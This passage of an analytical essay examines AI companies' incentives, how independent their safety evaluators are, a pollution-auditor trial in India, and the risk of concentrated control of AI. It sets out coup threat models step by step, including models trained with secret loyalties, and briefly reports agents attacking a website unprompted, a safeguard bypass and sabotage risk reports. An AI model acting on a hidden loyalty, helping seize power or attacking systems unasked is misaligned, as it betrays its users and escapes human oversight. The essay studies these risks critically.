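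The collective-action reply is valid up to a point, but it can excuse almost anything. Memorandum observes that every participant in every arms race has used the same logic. Each company can also believe that it is careful and its rivals are reckless, but they can't all be right.

How much a company can slow down alone depends on its lead. If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, six weeks is a substantial part of what Anthropic could give up alone. Amodei puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so the American companies could delay much longer without losing their lead over China if they all agreed to it. But a company that believes its own warnings should at least be willing to give up most of whatever lead it has, and Anthropic has not committed to doing that.

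### What employees say, and what it costs them

Employees know more about unreleased models than almost anyone else, and their interests differ from their employer's. A hypothetical employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a warning lowered the share price by 10%.

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. Anthropic said many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed. The letter shows that worry about the pace of AI development is common inside the company. But signing was fairly safe once senior leaders had signed, and many people joined Anthropic because they already feared AGI. A thousand signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand strangers reaching the same conclusion independently.

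Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, writing that AI companies were racing towards superintelligence that improves itself and gambling with people's lives. NDTV reported that month that he left before his shares vested and became his to keep. Anthropic's record share sale was only weeks away, so he may have given up a lot of money. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed with him. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the posts had shocked her, but she suspected that some of the alarm was marketing ahead of the share sales. Her suspicion about the companies is reasonable, but marketing is a poor explanation for why someone would leave before he could profit.

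When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to The New York Times. After Vox revealed the terms that May, OpenAI dropped them, released most former employees from their promises and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he couldn't have known he would when he refused to sign.

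If most people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 had signed these agreements not to criticise it, their silence was almost no evidence that they approved. Anthropic has also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in 2024 and said that the company was removing the terms and that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

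Even without a contract, employees who hold valuable shares have a reason to keep quiet. We should therefore discount an employee's reassurance more than a warning, unless the employee expects the warning to raise the share price. Few employees could have been confident of that after what happened to AI stocks in September.

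## How independent are the people who check the companies?

Outside evaluators know more about frontier AI than almost anyone except the developers' own staff. But they depend on developers for access, and some of their donors have invested in AI companies. These ties don't show that their findings are wrong, but evidence from medicine suggests a sponsor's money can tilt findings without anyone faking data. A trial in India found that auditors report more honestly when someone other than the company they inspect chooses them, pays them and checks their work.

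### What sponsors' money does to medical research

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of research to favour the interests of those who pay for it. The best evidence comes from medicine, because many trials compare similar treatments and most declare who paid. In 2017 the Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers who assess medical evidence, reviewed 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, we would expect about 76 of 100 sponsored studies to find the same.

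The evidence on side effects is weaker. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes an earlier version of the review, in which sponsored studies were less likely to find harms. The 2017 version found no clear difference.

By the usual measures of quality, the sponsored studies were no worse than the others, and they were somewhat better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. So the bias probably comes from decisions that a check of the methods wouldn't catch.

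One of these decisions is what to measure. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examines 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. Almost all reported only indirect measures, such as cholesterol levels, rather than how many patients had heart attacks or died. Another decision is what to compare the drug with, since a sponsor can make its product look good by testing it against a low dose of a rival's. In the statin trials, the odds that the results favoured the drug under test were about 20 times higher when its maker paid for the trial than when the rival's maker did. That figure is very rough, because few trials allowed the comparison.

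After a trial, researchers can emphasise the outcomes that improved and say little about the rest. Sponsors can also leave a disappointing study unpublished. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues searched medical journals for 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Twenty-two of the other 36 were never published, and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive.

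*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* finds that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that only industry paid for and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Part of the difference may not come from bias, because companies rarely pay for a large trial of a drug they expect to fail.

In early research, industry studies can be less favorable to a drug than independent ones. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* finds that independent animal experiments showed larger benefits from statins than the industry's own. This may be because a company needs accurate results to decide whether to pay for human trials. AI developers may have similarly mixed incentives, since they need accurate tests to decide whether a model is safe to use but would prefer to publish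 reassuring results.

### Company money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked up computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among those whose funding they could trace, 52% had received money from large technology companies, and the figure was 58% among those who had written about ethics.

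Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of 2024's notable models to industry, up from 60% the year before. A university researcher who wants to study a frontier model therefore usually has to use a company's product, and sometimes needs the company's permission.

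Companies have funded academics for longer in social media than in AI. A January 2026 preprint by Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that half of the social media research in leading journals had ties to the industry, and that most of those papers didn't disclose them. Researchers with such ties were less likely to study the effects of the platforms' own features.

These studies measure who pays, who hires and what researchers study. None of them tests whether company-funded AI researchers reach different conclusions about the same question. That is easier to test in medicine, where many teams compare the same two drugs, than in AI, where researchers rarely repeat one another's work and models change within months. So we have good evidence that industry influences what AI researchers study, but only the analogy with medicine to suggest that it also changes their conclusions.

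### Who pays the evaluators

METR, the non-profit that Anthropic chose as an embedded evaluator, relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to its *Updates*.

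METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. The donors it names include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It can't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. METR's founder once described a looser policy in a forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, which said METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding.

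METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. It needs access to a model to evaluate it, but it also uses the tokens for other work, and would have to pay for that use if a developer withdrew them. Other AI safety groups receive similar gifts. OpenAI gave MATS, a non-profit that trains new safety researchers, access to ChatGPT and Codex, which MATS's *Financial Transparency* values at $120,000.

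Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment from the companies they check. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work", as in older industries. Payment would let evaluators grow without relying on a few rich donors, but it could also make them afraid of losing a client.

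Epoch AI, which produces many of the best public estimates of who owns AI chips, relies heavily on funding from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026, including $22.7 million in October.

Epoch AI has also taken money from a developer. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test that Epoch AI had built. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems and solutions. Its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, people should have known about the arrangement when they judged the score.

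### Donors who own AI shares

Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes figures in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated it at no more than 0.8% of the company. At the price of Anthropic's share sale, 0.8% would be worth about $12 billion.

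Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, added that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving itself. These replies largely answer the charge that Moskovitz is enriching himself. But a foundation that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when their price rises, so its staff and the groups it supports could still benefit.

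The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly recommends how Jaan Tallinn should give away his money. Tallinn still owned Anthropic shares when the company went public. Both donors feared AGI before they owned any part of Anthropic, so their investments can't explain why they started funding AI safety. But those investments could still affect which companies grant recipients feel comfortable criticising.

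### The charge against METR

Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) names David Sacks, the White House adviser, among the critics of METR's closeness to the big AI companies. The critics say METR can't check Anthropic because they share financial backers, former colleagues and friends. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that sceptics of the industry consider these ties unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

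The most elaborate version comes from Kevin Bass, a newsletter writer whose post drew nearly 5 million views in September 2026. Bass claims that Moskovitz's Anthropic wealth pays for METR and for journalism that spreads fear of AI, and that METR gives Anthropic kind reviews in return. Protos reported his claims without checking them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits he can't prove it.

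| Claim | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Anthropic pays METR | METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it uses their models free |
| METR's donors have invested in Anthropic | True of some, including Tallinn |
| Moskovitz's Anthropic shares pay for METR | Not established |
| METR's staff have ties to Anthropic's | True, and METR discloses them |
| METR's leaders have family ties to Anthropic's | Not shown; the best-known marriage involves a former funder |
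| METR is lenient towards Anthropic | Little evidence either way |

METR's link to Anthropic's investors is clearer than Bass makes it look, but it runs through different people. METR's own list of funders doesn't include Coefficient Giving, but it does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded. Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Jane Street, whose staff give to METR as individuals, has also invested in Anthropic.

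METR also has ties to AI companies through its staff. It grew out of ARC Evals, a team at a research centre run by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and other staff came from Anthropic. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But former employees of a developer aren't necessarily loyal to it. Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, accused his former employer, OpenAI, of using economic research for advocacy.

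METR's family tie to Anthropic is more distant. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, which under its earlier name funded the research centre that METR came from. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic himself. These ties are a good reason to look closely at Coefficient Giving's decisions about Anthropic, but they don't put Karnofsky in charge of METR.

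METR says publicly that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. Gyges doesn't think disclosure is enough, since an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. He also doubts that an organisation with about 35 employees can keep track of one with thousands.

METR's work on Anthropic includes both criticism and reassurance. In spring 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. METR has also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, so it has criticised both Anthropic and a competitor. A better test of leniency would be to compare METR's assessment of a model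 with a separate assessment of the same model by an evaluator without these donors.

### Permission to look and to publish

Even without paying an evaluator, a developer can influence it by deciding what it may see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

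Developers can also limit what evaluators publish. METR cut some details from its 2025 report on GPT-5, including extracts of the model's reasoning and specifics of a checklist of assurances. METR employee Lucas Sato said the cuts hadn't affected the conclusions. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review the text because METR hadn't intended the report as formal oversight. METR (2026) went further with Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, reading the full version and publishing its opinion of Anthropic's redactions.

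In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more open during the talks. Under the terms it announced on 15 October, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted text.

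These terms are much better than evaluators usually get, but customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

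Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can remove METR from the building. METR could tell the public if that happened, which would embarrass Anthropic. But METR would lose its best source of information, so its staff have a reason to avoid an argument unless they think the issue is serious.

### Researchers with less to gain

Researchers who don't need a developer's permission to work can speak more freely about the general danger, but they know less about unreleased models. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Others answered a question specifically about humans failing to control AI, and their median was 10%.

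The second answer should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. The difference suggests that these estimates are rough impressions that depend heavily on wording. Still, many researchers take the danger seriously. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance.

Only about 15% of the people invited responded. Even if none of the others saw a 10% chance, about 6–8% of everyone invited did. The real share is probably much higher, but we can't tell how much higher.

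Most respondents to the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites were academics, so widespread worry doesn't depend on company salaries. But the survey's main results combine academics with company researchers, so they don't show whether company researchers are more worried. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, isn't disinterested either, because it has received money from Open Philanthropy and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

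Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. He had invested in Cohere, a smaller AI developer, so strict regulation could cost him money. Yoshua Bengio has spent his career mainly in universities. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, with support from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. He is independent of the frontier developers but shares donors with the AI safety groups.

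Academics without company salaries also disagree with Hinton and Bengio. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control. Without financial interests in the debate, people would still disagree about how the technology will develop.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

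The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They worked with the state's pollution regulator, included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and randomly assigned half of them to new rules:

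1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. An independent agency repeated some of the measurements on unannounced visits. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

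Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The worst results were for particulate matter, an air pollutant. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest but real improvement compared with how widely plants' readings usually vary. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because they expected the regulator to see accurate reports and punish them.

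The same auditors reported more honestly at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Price also mattered. Before the trial, plants could buy an audit for $200–300, less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests some auditors never took them.

Because the plants received all four changes together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but that part of the analysis wasn't randomised. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* attributes much of the study's influence on policy to the regulator's close involvement.

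### Auditing AI companies the same way

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Repeat checks by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Very few |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | Central pool | 20% of readings |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors | None announced |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | None announced |

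Accenture's arrangement is the closest to Gujarat's old rules. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. So the billion dollars isn't simply a fee, although The American Conservative's account suggested it was. Anthropic itself thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source exists yet.

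Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Even a contract worth $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, so Accenture could afford to lose it. The bigger conflict is that Accenture uses Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, more widely than any other customer. If its evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, they could disrupt their own firm's work.

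Illinois will require large developers to have independent audits, which will make it harder for a company to stop cooperating with its evaluators. But Gujarat's old audits were compulsory too, and a plant that didn't submit one risked closure. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for inaccurate reports. A plant couldn't use the same firm for more than three years in a row. Even so, 29% of audits were false. An audit requirement like Illinois', or a register of auditors like California's, may therefore achieve little if developers can still choose and pay their own auditors.

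A system closer to the Gujarat trial would charge developers a levy and have a public body assign their evaluators. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $33 million, nearly half of what METR raised from donors in six months. If a few more companies paid, the fund could support several evaluators without money from Tallinn or Moskovitz.

Random assignment would be harder for AI, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and a developer could prepare for all of them. AI also has no clear legal limits like those in Gujarat. An agency can take a second sample from the same chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is hiding its goals. Stanciuc notes that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

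Repeat checks would be the easiest part to introduce now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient report would bring an evaluator $5 million in future contracts, but being caught would lose it $40 million in business. With a 20% chance of a check, the expected cost of leniency would be $8 million, more than the evaluator would gain. Anthropic could let a second team repeat a random fifth of Accenture's tests on dangerous abilities without a new law or fund. It could start with tests that have clear answers, such as whether Claude can break into a particular computer system.

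## Is concentrated control of AI itself a catastrophic risk?

Concentrated control of AI could lead to catastrophe even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. A few people could use obedient AI to seize power, or most people could slowly lose influence because companies and governments no longer need them. Both dangers depend on AI that can replace most workers, which today's models can't do. Some heads of AI companies have acknowledged that their companies' power is a risk, but the safety frameworks described earlier set no limit on it. In 2026 the US government showed it could take a frontier developer's best models off the market within hours, but this mostly gave the president's administration more power rather than spreading power more widely.

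### A coup without people

Rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation. A coup can fail if soldiers won't fire on a crowd or civil servants stay at home. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove this protection:

1. AI becomes as good as the best people at military planning, hacking, weapons design and running organisations.
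2. A head of state or of an AI company replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
3. These systems plan the seizure of power and control the drones and robots that carry it out.
4. Nobody can stop the coup by refusing to take part, because machines now do the jobs of the people who might have refused.

Plotters could also control AI covertly, by giving a model a secret loyalty while helping to train it. The model would serve its users normally until the plotters needed it. An army might unknowingly build its own systems on that model, and the model might pass the loyalty on to successors it helps to train. Exclusive access is another danger. If a company keeps its best model to itself, its leaders could plot with the help of thousands of copies running around the clock, while everyone else has only weaker models.

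The argument depends on the AI being obedient, the plotters being well ahead of their opponents, and armies letting AI control weapons without strong safeguards. None of these is certain. The leading developers are only a few months apart, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. A plotter who gave such agents weapons might lose control of the agents too. An AI company also has no army, but a head of state already commands one and could gradually replace its soldiers with AI.

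Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, even when the developers' own leaders ask. They also want outsiders to inspect models for secret loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the most powerful systems.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, it argues, partly because they depend on people. In the American economy, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of income pays for labour. If AI did the work more cheaply, most of that labour income would go to the owners of AI, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A company that kept people in charge on principle would lose customers to one that didn't.

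Governments would change for similar reasons. They have needed citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and fight wars, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend the vote. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to change laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to reverse.

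In the milder version, people grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They think that making each AI obey its designers isn't enough, because every company could have perfectly obedient AI and still use it to do whatever competition rewards.

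The argument assumes that AI can do nearly every job, that institutions neglect people they don't need, and that people don't organise in time to stop this. The second assumption is open to doubt, since governments court pensioners for their votes even though pensioners do little paid work. But a government that ignored pensioners would still have to deal with their working children and with soldiers who have grandparents, so their example is only weak reassurance about a world where machines do nearly all the work.

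Oil-rich countries provide a partial test. Many governments that depend on oil revenue give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that voters could keep their influence if they secured a share of the income from AI while they still had bargaining power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A country with mass unemployment and angry voters might not keep building data centres. Voters rejected data centres in nearly every local contest in 2026, though mostly for reasons other than fear of AI.

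This second danger doesn't depend on how many companies lead the industry. Breaking up OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would make it harder for any one company to stage a coup, but a hundred small AI companies competing fiercely could replace workers just as fast.

### One AGI project or several?

Some people want Western governments to combine their countries' AGI work into a single project, like the Manhattan Project. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines the case for this. A single project would end the race among Western companies, and its staff would have fewer sites to protect from spies. It could also pause without being overtaken by a Western competitor.

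The effect on China is much less certain. If a single project moved faster than today's companies, it might gain enough of a lead to spend more time on safety, or it might frighten China into speeding up. Government bureaucracy might instead slow the project down. A single project would also have fewer sites to attack, but each would be a more valuable target.

The main argument against a single project is that its leaders would have no domestic rival with comparable AI. Customers couldn't take their business elsewhere, worried employees would have no competitor to join, and nobody outside could easily tell whether the project's models had secret loyalties. Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a single project would be better overall, but they tentatively guess that it would be worse because it would concentrate power.

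People who worry most about losing control of AI may prefer one project because every additional project is another chance for a fatal mistake. The table shows the combined risk of a takeover by people or by AI. It assumes that the leaders of a single project would have a 10% chance of seizing power, that having five rival projects would cut the total risk of a seizure to 2%, and that each project's chance of losing control is independent of the others'.

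| Chance that each project loses control of its AI | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 6.8% |
| 3% | 12.7% | 15.8% |

With these invented numbers, five projects are safer if the technology is fairly easy to control, and one is safer if it isn't. The projects probably wouldn't be fully independent, since companies use similar methods and could all make the same mistake. In that case, extra projects would add less risk than the table shows. But a race would leave each of the five less time for safety, which would increase the risk.

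A compromise would be to let one closely monitored project train the largest base models and have competing companies turn them into products. The companies couldn't race to train bigger models, and the project couldn't charge monopoly prices to the public or lobby with the profits. But somebody would still have to stop the project's staff from secretly using the models for themselves.

Governments could also build AGI together, an idea the research group Forethought explores in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). This might reassure countries that would otherwise fear an American monopoly. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Members of an international project would therefore need to agree in advance on rules for who controls it, since they might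 not be able to impose them after it succeeded.

### What the companies say about their own power

Amodei has written about this more directly than the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he lists AI companies among the groups that might use AI to seize power, although he worries more about the Chinese government. He notes that companies control data centres and could influence their millions of users. He thinks ordinary corporate governance probably won't be enough, and suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile weapons or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without oversight.

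Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. OpenAI had already promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that came close to AGI first. That would make a race less dangerous but strengthen one organisation's position, so the two promises conflict to some extent.

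Hassabis seems to have written less about corporate power. DeepMind tried for years to negotiate more independence from Google and failed. In February 2025 he co-wrote the post in which Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. He argued there that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. This is a case for combining corporate and state power, as long as the state is democratic.

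The companies' safety frameworks set no threshold for misuse of AI by company leaders. The nearest thing to a control is in the rules for some models' behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone, explicitly including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

Davidson and colleagues recommend this kind of refusal, but Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so it could remove the rule. The constitution also doesn't fully apply to some of Anthropic's specialised models. A company that took the danger seriously could let outside evaluators check its unreleased and specialised models for secret loyalties, and give them records of how its leaders use those models.

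### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Amodei had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose their targets without human control. In March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the government to stop contractors from using Claude in government work, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

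Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled in opposite ways. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful and was an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for its speech. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

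The case is hard because both sides have reasonable fears. If Anthropic can decide what Claude will do for the army, a private company has some control over the policy of an elected government. But if the government can blacklist any supplier whose AI refuses an order, suppliers will be reluctant to build in the refusals that might stop a coup.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, didn't think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The distinction between open and hidden restrictions is useful because generals can plan around a published limit or choose another supplier, which they can't do if a loyalty is secret.

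The dispute also shows that a company's warnings about AI can be used against it. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI when it asked the court not to rehear the case. The government also opposed a rehearing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

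So far the designation has hurt Anthropic less than its name suggests. The ruling covers only Defense Department work. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its record share sale went ahead two months after the ruling.

### Eighteen days without Fable

The export controls of June 2026 gave the government much more direct power over Anthropic. On 12 June the company received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It couldn't check its customers' nationality quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) criticizes the letter for giving no details of the security concern. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude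 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including several of its own older ones, and said all could produce the same attack code as Fable. If that is right, the order did little for security. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had trained a filter to block the technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help test them, and significant computing power.

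Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but the government got that power without such a process. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, but said it didn't think this should become "the long-term default", according to Hadas Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

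Anthropic's relationship with the administration improved during these talks. By late June an administration source was telling Axios that the company "has worked positively with the government", but the Pentagon was still defending the blacklisting in court.

### The White House accord and the FTC

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump called it "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Congress passed no law, so neither legislators nor the public can enforce the companies' promises.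 The accord gives the companies the president's approval to police themselves, and gives him influence that depends on the two sides staying on good terms.

The next day the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices and harm to consumers. This is a more serious check because such investigations can end in civil penalties. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October the commission demanded documents about accidents, safeguards and marketing. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the investigation concerns consumers, whereas an earlier commission study examined how cloud companies' investments affect competition. The investigation may make the companies more careful without reducing their power.

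The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to a White House task force that seems more concerned with keeping the American industry ahead than with regulating it. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the subpoenas became public. The attorneys general don't work for the president, so their lawsuit spreads power more than the accord does. The court cases also spread power more than the accord, because judges can rule against either Anthropic or the Pentagon.

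The export controls and the accord mostly combined corporate and state power. They reduced the risk that a company's leaders would misuse AI unnoticed, but did little to reduce the risk of misuse by a president. Early access to the strongest models helps the government find dangerous flaws. It could also give the executive branch the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, unless Congress and the courts have technical staff who can use the same models.
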